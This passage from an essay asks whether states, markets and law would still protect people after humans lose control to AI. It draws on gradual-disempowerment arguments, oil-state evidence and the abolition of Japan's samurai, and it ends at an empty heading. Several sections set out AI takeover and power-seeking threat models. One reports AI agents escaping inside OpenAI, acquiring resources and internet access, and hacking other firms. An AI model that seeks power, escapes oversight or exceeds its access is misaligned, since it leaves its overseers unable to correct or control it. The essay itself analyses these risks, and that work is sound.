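# Would institutions still protect people after humans lose control to AI? The argument for pessimism and its critics

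## The argument in steps, and the terms it uses

Some AI researchers and writers argue that governments, markets and laws will stop serving people once humans no longer control advanced AI. They expect extinction or a dystopia, meaning a lasting future in which people survive but live badly or have no say. Their critics answer that ownership, law or goodwill could still protect people who no longer do useful work. The dispute is partly about technology, but mostly about the older question of why institutions protect anyone at all.

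Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or human organisation. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. They cite the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

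An AI is aligned when it pursues what the people it serves want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper at the centre of the debate, also applies the word to institutions. In the paper's usage, an institution is aligned to the extent that it produces outcomes people want, whether or not those outcomes are just. Every AI in an economy could do what its owner wants while the economy moves away from what people want, so aligning individual AIs would not guarantee an aligned economy.

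Loss of control is the point after which people can no longer correct, replace or redirect the AI systems that run important institutions. People are disempowered when they can no longer command significant resources or influence outcomes. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. Kulveit and colleagues would count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. A post-singularity world is one that follows AI-driven change so fast that earlier experience may no longer be a guide.

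Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. They criticize most of the literature for never defining the term. By their definition, people could lose control because AI disrupts something they rely on, even if no AI gains control. The narrower definition is more useful for questions about institutions because it depends on who can still overrule whom.

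### Three routes to loss of control

In the best-known scenario, AI systems seize power. The philosopher Bales (2024) reconstructs the reasoning behind it in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. AI systems come to outdo people in many fields and perhaps to outnumber them, and companies and armies use them everywhere. Some of the systems pursue goals. Money, technology and influence help with almost any goal, so many of these systems will try to get them, and they may not stop at a modest amount because more is usually more useful. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system's goals include human flourishing. Bales doubts parts of this argument and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

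There is now some small-scale evidence of the behaviour, though it is still far short of taking over a country. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), which looks back on the year since the book of the same name, describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, coordinated to get resources and internet access, and were hacking other companies by July.

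In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without anyone having to seize power. A firm gives its purchasing to an AI because the AI does it faster, a ministry does the same with its casework, and organisations that hold back fall behind. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, takes this possibility seriously but doubts that there will be a sudden takeover. Skorburg argues that AI agents are currently too unreliable for a takeover, but fears the changes needed to make them reliable, which will mostly involve rebuilding human work around them.

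People might also give up control on purpose. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco consider rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes still available. One man who builds AI at a large company told her that he would prefer a different future but could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that he was more afraid of everyone dying. She also quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who would let an AI arrange the world as it saw fit if its makers had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could become sure of that, and when most of humanity would get to consent. Her evidence comes mostly from conversations during her first three weeks in the city. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites her estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover,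 but this figure is one observer's guess.

People began to argue publicly about this view in late November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that many inside the AI company Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to attribute this view to him. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta have also warned against a handover or a loss of human control, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

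Williams does not believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, but argues that the companies reject handover without having another plan. Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad as handover, except not building superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak does propose using AI monitoring to keep people in charge, but he expects people to lose control quickly on the present course.

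These routes leave institutions in different states. AIs that had seized power might have no use for parliaments or banks, in which case it would make little sense to ask whether those still protect people. After a handover, people's protection would depend on whether the AI's goodwill was real and lasted. Gradual disempowerment leaves courts, elections and bank accounts in place, at least formally, so an argument about institutions has the most to explain in this case.

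### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues build their case on six claims:

1. Governments, economies and cultures broadly produce what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them explicitly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. People also steer them implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
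3. As the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of steering weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AIs may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can worsen failures elsewhere.
6. If many of them fail together, people will probably end up disempowered, perhaps unable even to feed themselves, and that would be an existential catastrophe.

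Implicit steering matters most. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. An economy in which people produce for other people tends to serve people without anyone intending it. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply a customer's coffee because they want wages, and the customer can buy it because customers earn wages too. If AI does the work, both the suppliers and the customers lose their wages. Explicit steering also weakens, since a boycott has little effect when the boycotters have little to spend.

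Governments likewise need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the regime. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken that check. The paper's third case is culture. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a creed that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AIs that produce ideas and pass them to one another would remove that limit on how harmful a creed can get.

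People would go along with this mostly because of competition. An employer of AI labour pays no minimum wage or social security contributions, and can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power. People stop training for work they expect AI to take, which makes AI more likely to take it. And a country that keeps humans in every decision on principle may become weaker than a rival that does not.

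The claim about implicit steering is hard to test, and Kulveit and colleagues partly admit this when they say that nobody has ever seen its absence. The evidence has to come from partial cases, such as rentier states, whose governments rely more on oil revenue than on taxes. Dependence on people also does not guarantee them much protection, since states that needed their populations have still seized property and committed genocide. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. In their view, dependence therefore enforced a minimum standard of treatment, though a low one, and AI would remove it.

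One objection is that the economy, culture and the state keep one another in check. For example, voters can regulate companies that stop serving people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the influence these systems have on one another can harm people as easily as help them. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes.

Their more original reply is that repairing one system often means relying more on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. People can still buy things, but they now depend on payments from a government that no longer depends on their taxes, so leverage shifts from them to the government. Similarly, a state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Finally, the pressure to replace people acts on all the systems at once,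 so none stays sound enough to repair the others.

The point about redistribution is the best in the paper because it shows how the standard remedy for lost wages could cause the next problem. It does not show that a government will mistreat people who depend on it, which is an empirical question. Even Mowshowitz, a strong supporter, has reservations here. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he thinks the link between taxation and representation matters less than ordinary people's ability to rebel or refuse to work.

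Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish a milder end state from a harsher one. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer through shares or state payments, while their part in economic decisions shrinks toward nothing. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. Much depends on how the milder state would turn into the harsher one, but the paper offers a list of possible mechanisms more than a worked model.

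### Four reasons why an institution protects a group

Explicit and implicit steering do not explain every case of protection. Most states protect small children, who neither vote nor work. A fuller list has four reasons: need, power, concern and shared rules. Need, which is roughly implicit steering, means that the institution depends on the group's work, taxes or soldiers. Power, which is roughly explicit steering, means that the group can vote out, strike against, sue or overthrow those in charge. Concern means that those in charge care about the group for its own sake. Shared rules may also protect a group, because the powerful would endanger themselves by breaking them. For example, a bank that cheats its smallest depositor frightens the large ones, so the small depositor's money is fairly safe even if the bank neither needs nor likes the depositor.

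In these terms, the pessimist argues that AGI removes need and loss of control removes power. Concern and shared rules might still protect people, but the pessimist thinks neither is likely to hold, and concludes that institutions will stop protecting people.

The step about need is nearly right, except on timing. AGI covers mental work, so people who can lift, fix and carry things stay useful until robots are good and cheap. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher known as Davidad, who thought for this reason that extinction was 10–20 years away, even though an irrecoverable loss of control might be only 1–5 years off. The step about power is true almost by definition, since votes and lawsuits are ways of correcting or replacing whoever runs an institution. People would lose some of their power earlier, when they are no longer needed. A strike, for example, works only while the employer needs the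 strikers.

Concern and shared rules remain, and the six claims barely address them. The pessimists' main argument against concern is again competition. They expect a company or state that spends resources on people who contribute nothing to lose ground to one that does not. Mowshowitz observes that humans keep monkeys alive because many humans want to and have resources to spare, and he doubts that competing AIs would have as much to spare. The argument is weaker if one AI or one country is so far ahead that it has no serious rivals, or if looking after people costs very little compared with what the economy produces. In either case, an AI or country that looked after people would lose little ground by doing so.

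Shared rules protect a weak group only while the strong cannot safely make an exception of it. The pessimist therefore has to show that AIs, or their owners, could take people's property or ignore their rights without weakening the rules that the strong use among themselves. This could happen because people are easy to tell apart from AIs and because, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, a legal system could grow so complicated that people could no longer use it without AI help. It is much less clear whether it would happen, and much of the disagreement between pessimists and their critics is about that.

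### Which interests, and whose control

"Human interests" covers survival, welfare and self-government, and people could lose some of these without losing all of them. Bales draws a related distinction within disempowerment between "incapacitation", the loss of people's ability to get food and shelter and build a decent life, and "disenfranchisement", humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation goes. He adds "domination", where AIs hold illegitimate power over people.

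The pessimist's argument is strongest about self-government, because people who lose control more or less automatically lose that too. It is weaker about welfare, because an institution can treat people well without asking them, and relative disempowerment may be such a case. It requires the most assumptions to reach extinction. Those in charge must neither care about people nor feel bound by rules that cover them, and they must also either want the resources that keep people alive or let the farms and supply chains decay. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting it remains speculative. He is writing about AI seizing control, but the same caution applies to the pessimist's argument.

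"Humans lose control" is ambiguous too. Chin and colleagues stress that control is relative, so one group can have it while another has lost it. If a handful of people keep command of the AIs, most humans have lost control but humanity has not. Bales would not speak of disenfranchisement even under a single human dictator. For everyone outside the ruling group, need and power would be just as absent as under AI rule. But the rulers would be human, with relatives and compatriots and perhaps a conscience, so concern is more likely, and mass death looks less likely than under AI rule. The prospects for self-government are no better, because a dictator with an automated army has less reason to share power than one who must keep soldiers loyal.

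If all humans lose control, any concern for people has to come from the AIs, so it matters a great deal whether anyone has aligned them with people in general and not just with particular owners. Mowshowitz argues that even wide ownership leads to this loss of control, because if every person, company and government had an obedient superintelligence, each would have to let it make the decisions or lose to others who did.

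### Where the argument came from and who disputes it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early version of the argument in 2002. One of the existential risks he listed was that, as Kulveit and colleagues quote him, "our core values are eroded by evolutionary development". In his 2004 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, he argued that competition might keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while eliminating every kind of being that people care about, and that under some conditions only global coordination could prevent this. In this version, the loss comes entirely from the selection of the fittest, and institutions hardly figure.

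Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, related the worry more closely to actual AI in his 2019 post *What failure looks like*. He thought a sudden loss of power unlikely. Machine learning is good at optimising what people can measure, which is often a poor stand-in for what they want. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime without preventing any crime. As AI pushes harder on such measures, society could do well by its own statistics while people lose control of its direction. The post also describes a more violent possibility, in which training produces "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence, come to dominate a system and cause a sudden breakdown. More recently, according to *AI #195* (2026), an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Christiano warned on a podcast in November 2026 that AI able to do all remote work, or to overthrow governments, might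 arrive within a year.

Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors, among them David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, shifted the emphasis from what AI training does to why states and markets serve people. Their paper appeared in January 2025, with a version at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, later that year. By October 2026 the subject had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. Kulveit and Duvenaud remain the argument's best-known academic defenders. Mowshowitz goes further, calling gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome for any world where people manage to align their AIs.

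Mowshowitz responds at most length to the economist Tyler Cowen, who asks when humans were ever in control. Cowen sees no real argument that AIs would collude against people, since American and Chinese AIs seem unlikely to collude even with each other, and he expects lasting checks and balances. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument on collusion, because the paper's scenario doesn't involve any. Cowen's question about control may also help the pessimists. If nobody was ever in control, then incentives must have protected people, and the paper predicts that those incentives will disappear.

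The exchange led Mowshowitz to add a seventh claim, which he thinks the paper leaves unstated. The claim is that owners will let their AIs act on their own, because owners who insist on supervising them will lose to owners who don't. Without it, a critic can say that AIs are property and so serve their owners. Tom Davidson's critique starts from the possibility that AI could do the work while people continue to own the capital.

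## Oil states: governments that do not depend on taxpayers

Of all modern states, oil exporters come closest to having a government that can pay its bills without its people's work. If people are protected mainly because institutions need them, the citizens of these states should fare badly. Some do, but others have free hospitals and can expect a government job, although they cannot vote their ruler out.

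### How a rentier state works

In economics, rent is income from owning something scarce, such as land or an oil field, rather than from work or risk. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani made the rentier state a standard idea in the study of Arab politics. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) sets four conditions for such a state: rent dominates the economy, it comes from abroad, only a few people produce it while the rest distribute or spend it, and the government receives most of it. The Arab oil states of the time fitted these conditions well. At most 2–3% of their workers produced and distributed the oil wealth, yet oil supplied more than 90% of the government's budget.

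A government with that kind of income has little reason to tax, so it doesn't need to bargain with citizens over what they will pay. Beblawi argues that citizens who pay no taxes ask for much less say in government. Its main task becomes handing out money. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait began buying land from leading families at prices that had little to do with its market value. Gulf governments later provided free or nearly free schools and health care, and a public job for most citizens who wanted one. Citizenship also became a source of income, because foreigners who wanted to do business needed a local sponsor, who took a share of the proceeds.

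Oil can also weaken citizens in ways that have little to do with tax. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, points out that oil money can pay for a bigger army and secret police. He also considers the possibility that oil-based growth skips some of the social changes that growth usually brings, such as wider education and more specialised jobs. Workers with specialised skills are hard to replace, which gives them leverage over those in charge. Of all these routes, workers' lack of leverage is the closest to what people fear from AI.

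### Taxpayers, soldiers and the vote

European history seems to show the reverse, that governments become more responsive when they depend on taxpayers. Kings in early modern England and France wanted money, and the people who had it wanted representation in return. Kulveit and colleagues rely here on Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive because they depended on their people for labour, taxes and military service. They add that even autocrats had to invest in education, and that in South Korea and Taiwan this helped bring about democracy two generations later.

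The idea that taxation leads people to demand accountability holds in fewer places than its popularity suggests. Ross quotes the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation had ever had this effect in that region. Heavy taxes led to revolts, especially in the countryside, but the rebels did not go on to press for democracy. Jordan fits the theory better. Laurie Brand's study found that pressure for political representation grew there after foreign aid and money sent home by emigrants fell in the 1980s.

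The part about soldiers has some statistical support. *The martial origins of democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2017) compared countries' records of conscription and voting rights since the Napoleonic wars. Conscription made countries more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime. That looks like a bargain, because a state needs its soldiers most when it is fighting. *Education and Military Rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues) found that states invested more in education when they faced military threats, and that democracies responded to threats more strongly than autocracies. But it also found that democratic institutions were associated with lower investment in education overall, so schooling is a poor measure of how much say people have.

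Fear of revolution may have mattered more than either. Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied European countries from 1820 to 1938, using unrest in neighbouring countries to estimate how threatened each government felt. They found robust evidence that the threat of revolution led governments to extend the vote, and weaker evidence that war did. Of the four reasons for protection, revolution belongs under power and conscription mostly under need. A state that no longer needed its taxpayers might therefore still make concessions to them if they could threaten it.

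### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the theory to AI in a 2025 essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*, which includes a version of Laine's earlier essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. They start from the claim that need and power are the only reasons states and companies look after ordinary people, and they explicitly rule out kindness.

A state that taxes workers gains from building schools, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Once AI does the work and AI companies pay the taxes, schools no longer bring in revenue. Similarly, Silicon Valley firms gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because programmers could leave for a competitor, but a firm that runs on AI has no employees to retain. A common reply is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine agree, but argue that nobody with money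 would have a reason to pay for the schools. Companies could trade land, energy, chips and robots with one another and with governments, without needing ordinary customers.

Drago and Laine expect the curse from AI to be worse than the one from oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them, whereas AI does not run out and keeps improving. AI could also replace the soldiers and officials whom an oil state still has to employ. They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would say the curse was taking hold if AI profits came to supply a similar share of revenue in rich countries as oil does in those two.

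A country that lived on its own AI would not be a rentier state by Beblawi's definition, which requires the rent to come from abroad. He thought rent earned at home could not last without a large productive sector to pay it, and such a sector meant a productive class of people. But this difference does little to help critics of the intelligence curse, because if machines were the productive sector, most citizens would have as little part in production as they do in Kuwait.

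The more serious question is how closely institutions follow incentives. Drago and Laine concede that cultures and governments have a lot of inertia, but they think incentives prevail in the long run. One of their examples is ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron later armed whole populations, and power and wealth became more widely spread. This is a good example of military need shaping who has power, but the change took centuries, and we can infer little from it about what a modern government with courts and a constitution would do after its revenue changed.

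### Does oil keep countries undemocratic?

Ross ran the first careful statistical test of the oil theory, with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured oil by the value of fuel exports as a share of GDP. Greater reliance on oil predicted a lower democracy score five years later, after allowing for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of rich countries and how democratic the country already was. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of non-fuel minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them rather than to the state.

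The damage was greatest in poor countries. Ross imagined a nation of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year. It would lose 0.93 points on the scale if its income were $800 per person, but only 0.16 if its income were $8,000.

Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil in these results was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself at other times. The method addresses the problem that countries with oil differ from countries without it in many ways that are hard to measure. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built a much larger challenge on the same idea, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. They concluded that only eight of 53 countries that relied on natural resources might have suffered politically from doing so.

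Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries could not reveal anything. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, and only after that did the money reach the rulers. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, they compared how often countries with and without significant oil income became democracies:

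| Period | Yearly chance without oil | Yearly chance with oil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the rates in the last row, about 53% of countries without oil would become democratic within 20 years, compared with 27% of those with it. The effect after 1980 also held in models with fixed effects. This pattern is probably the best evidence for the rentier mechanism, because oil seems to matter only once the state gets the money. It also suggests that whether AI profits stayed with companies or went to governments would matter a great deal.

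But the oil countries' own rate barely changed after 1980, while the rate elsewhere more than doubled. So the table shows that rulers could avoid granting people power, not that they could take away power people already had. The pessimist needs the second claim to hold for today's democracies, and the evidence for it is mixed. Lall (2017), in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, re-estimated seven well-known studies after filling in missing data statistically. Autocracies publish less about themselves, so the usual practice of dropping incomplete records had left out many of the countries that mattered most. He found that oil both prolonged dictatorships and destabilised democracies, though again only in the later period.

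Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared each of 12 countries with a weighted blend of similar countries that had not had an oil shock. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

Other researchers doubt that oil generally hinders democracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the effect is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They say that the small Gulf principalities in the data are only those that survived, and that the effect disappears after correcting for this. Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies despite their oil, and oil money arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative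 link between oil and democracy worldwide. The link was too large to dismiss, but it varied a lot by region and with countries' institutions.

On balance, oil revenue that rulers control has probably helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. This supports the pessimist's view on self-government. But good institutions can apparently cancel the effect, so it is far from inevitable. None of these studies measured how well people lived.

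### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the standard counterexample. Drago and Laine report that it ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The economist Steinar Holden, whom they quote, cautions that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts, long before it found oil.

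Norway's government also never stopped needing its people. By Ross's figures, fuel exports came to 13% of Norway's GDP in 1995, against 38% in Oman and 46% in Kuwait. If oil brings in 30% of the government's revenue, the other 70% comes from elsewhere. So Norway shows that a strong democracy can handle a large amount of rent, but not what one would do if it had almost no other income.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a cleaner comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Each earned slightly more than $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, well below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from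 263 to 109 over the same period, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa, and most people stayed in abject poverty. The two mortality measures may differ slightly, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so that need cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog think rulers buy people off with public services when they face a credible threat of revolt, and otherwise keep the money. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during an armed rebellion in the south of the country.

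Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) overlook this variation in *Position*, a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is very hard to reconcile with Oman's fall in child mortality, one of the fastest anywhere. It also conflicts with Beblawi, who in 1987 already called public services in the Gulf oil states usually adequate and sometimes excellent. Venezuela has suffered terrible poverty in recent years, but the general claim is wrong. Citizens of the Gulf states have lived fairly well for half a century under governments that did not need their taxes and did not let them choose their rulers, which shows that welfare can last a long time without self-government.

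Only citizens enjoy that comfort, though. The Gulf states also rely on foreign workers for much of their labor, and these workers have no claim on the oil money. Because citizenship determines who benefits, citizens have a strong incentive to keep their number small.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Oil pays for a Gulf ruler's army, but he still depends on human soldiers and officials, as any other dictator does. If Eibl and Hertog are right, Omanis got their hospitals partly because they could rebel. An automated police force would remove that reason, so the comfort of Gulf citizens is weaker evidence for optimism than it first appears.

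Drago and Laine make this point themselves, along with two others. They argue that a ruler who buys people off still has an incentive to neglect them and could go back to repression at any time. That is true in principle, but Oman's bargain has lasted for decades. Their argument about surveillance and drones is much stronger, because it explains why a bargain that held under oil might fail under AI.

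Oil rulers are also human, with relatives, a religion and roots in the society they rule. Beblawi traces their generosity partly to a tribal tradition of buying loyalty, so it's hard to tell how much of it comes from concern and how much from prudence. Either way, nothing guarantees that an AI would share that generosity. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the essays in *The Intelligence Curse* seem to assume AI that can do every job but isn't dangerous. AI that could run every company could also run those that can make weapons. If so, the oil state is a guide only to the period when people still command the AI, which may be short.

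Some differences between oil states and an AI economy favour the optimist. Oman transformed its public services on resource income of about $8,000 a person, and an economy run by AI could be far richer than that. Drago and Laine rely here on the pessimists' usual argument from competition. Oil states can't settle that argument because their income depends on geology and world prices, so a sultan who built clinics did not lose his oil to a neighbour who spent less.

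### Taxing AI before the incentive fades

Irwin and colleagues conclude from the rentier comparison that governments should tax AI soon, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. They propose a token tax. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. The tax would add a percentage to that charge at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, a $1,000 bill would bring the government $100. The tax would apply only to use by final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt.

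The fiscal reason for it is straightforward. Irwin and colleagues borrow a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε reflects how much taxable work shrinks as taxes on it rise. With ε at 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the maximum is 46% of GDP when capital owners receive 40% of income, and under 10% when they receive 90%. A government that relied on income tax would have to find something else to tax.

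Collecting the tax would be harder than defining it, since AI companies count their own tokens and could misreport them. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies that run the models check the count from outside. If that failed, the cloud company would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system from within. Taxing people who run a model on their own machines remains an unsolved problem. The proposal's main attraction is that countries would collect the tax where people use AI, so a country with no data centres or AI companies of its own would still get revenue.

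Governments usually have reason enough to collect money, but in the rentier account their reason to spend it on citizens weakens. A token tax could speed this up, as Kulveit and colleagues warn about taxing AI profits. Taxing only final consumers would keep the government partly dependent on citizens, because the revenue would depend on people having money to spend on AI. However, Irwin and colleagues limit their proposal to the stage in which people are still the main consumers, and if most of those people lived on state payments, the government would partly be taxing money it had paid out itself.

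If Norway is the model, it is more urgent to settle early, by law, who controls the money. When the oil revenue arrived, Norwegians already had courts, a free press and the power to vote out their government. A law passed now could give every citizen a fixed share of AI tax revenue and make that share hard to repeal, but people would still need to be able to enforce it later.

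## Samurai and British landowners: elites that lost their function

Unlike citizens of the Gulf states, who did not have to give up an older role before the oil money arrived, people whose work AI takes over would lose a role they already had. In that respect they resemble two ruling classes of the nineteenth century. Japan's samurai were hereditary warriors and officials who lived on payments from their lords. Britain's landed families lived on rent from tenant farmers and dominated Parliament. Both lost their function and their hold on government, but most samurai ended up poor, while many British families stayed rich.

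Pessimists sometimes argue from the history of Europe's aristocracy that groups rarely or never keep their political power after losing all their economic power. If that is right, votes will not protect people for long once AI has taken their jobs. The cases of the samurai and British landowners support this argument less than one might expect, partly because these elites often lost their political power before their wealth.

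### Japan turns stipends into bonds

In 1868 men from four domains in southwestern Japan overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, and formed a government in the name of the Meiji emperor. Most of the new leaders were samurai, and they would soon abolish their own class. Sakeda and Akita, in *The Samurai Disestablished*, put the samurai at five or six percent of a population of about thirty million.

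A samurai family received a hereditary stipend, usually in rice, and owed its lord service in return. The new government abolished the lords' domains in 1871 and took over the stipends. It also wanted an army that could face Western empires, which meant large numbers of men with firearms. The conscription law of January 1873 required three years' service from all healthy men, whatever their status, according to TheCollector's *Why Did Japan Abolish the Samurai Class During the Meiji Restoration?*. The government was now paying hundreds of thousands of people for a service that conscripts could provide.

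Estimates of the cost differ. Nakamura reports in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* that the government's own figure in 1876 was about a third of its revenue. The online encyclopedia Samurai Archives puts the cost at up to half of revenue around 1873. Both may be right, because a tax and a voluntary buy-out cut the payments by 35% between those dates.

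Samurai lost much of their stipends before they received any compensation. By January 1870 the shogun's former retainers had lost about 82% of theirs. By 1871 stipends across the country, excluding the lords', were 44% lower than before the revolution. In December 1873 the government added a progressive tax on stipends, with rates from 0.2% to 35%. It set the proceeds aside for the army, so samurai were helping to pay for the conscripts who replaced them.

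The buy-out began at the same time. A samurai with a small hereditary stipend could exchange it for six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds, and the government later extended the offer to all samurai. Sakeda and Akita count 94,656 who accepted. Many were so poor that they spent the money on living costs, and the government stopped the scheme in July 1875.

In August 1876 it made the exchange compulsory for everyone who was left. The bonds were worth between 5 and 14 years' stipend, and people with smaller stipends got more years and a higher rate of interest. Nakamura gives these figures:

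| Yearly stipend | People | Average bond (yen) | Interest as share of previous income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 yen or more | 519 | 60,527 | 34–44% |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 15,377 | 1,628 | 46–74% |
| Under 100 yen | 262,317 | 415 | 88–98% |
| Stipends that holders could already sell | 35,304 | 265 | about 100% |

The last column makes the settlement look more generous than it was. Low-ranking samurai kept most of the income they had just before it, but earlier cuts had already left them very little. In the largest group, the average bond paid 8 sen a day (100 sen made one yen), while a labourer earned 24. Nakamura concludes that the whole process cancelled more than 60% of the stipends' value and was close to abolition without compensation. The great lords did far better. Sixty-seven of them received over 100,000 yen each and remained among the richest people in Japan.

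Several samurai revolts broke out in the mid-1870s. According to Samurai Archives' *Meiji period*, the largest began in 1877 in Satsuma, one of the domains that had brought the government to power, and was led by Saigō Takamori, who had helped to found that government. The government took eight months to defeat him. Most of the people in the last row of the table, who got the best terms, lived in Satsuma. Those terms look like a failed attempt to buy off the most dangerous province, although these people's stipends did differ legally from the others.

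The inflation that followed the war lowered the price of the bonds and reduced what their fixed interest could buy. Samurai sold their bonds quickly. In 1882–83, in districts that accounted for 31% of the bonds, they held only 17.8% of the amount issued there, and they had mortgaged many of the bonds they still held.

Some former samurai became officials, teachers, soldiers or policemen. Nakamura finds that most former samurai fell into hardship and many became wage earners. Fewer than one in ten bought shares in the new national banks, which older histories had treated as largely a samurai venture.

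Abei Iwane did much better. His domain had fought on the losing side in 1868, his father had killed himself, and Abei had spent about three months in prison. In 1874 he wrote an angry letter, translated by Sakeda and Akita, to the governor of his prefecture, who was obstructing his attempt to give up his stipend. Abei thought that anyone who lived on unearned income for a day robbed somebody else of a day's labour. By 1893 he was vice-president of the lower house of parliament, so a man from a defeated domain could still rise to high office. He was not typical, though, since only 10–20% of the samurai in his area were willing to surrender their stipends.

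### Britain's landowners lose Parliament and keep much of the money

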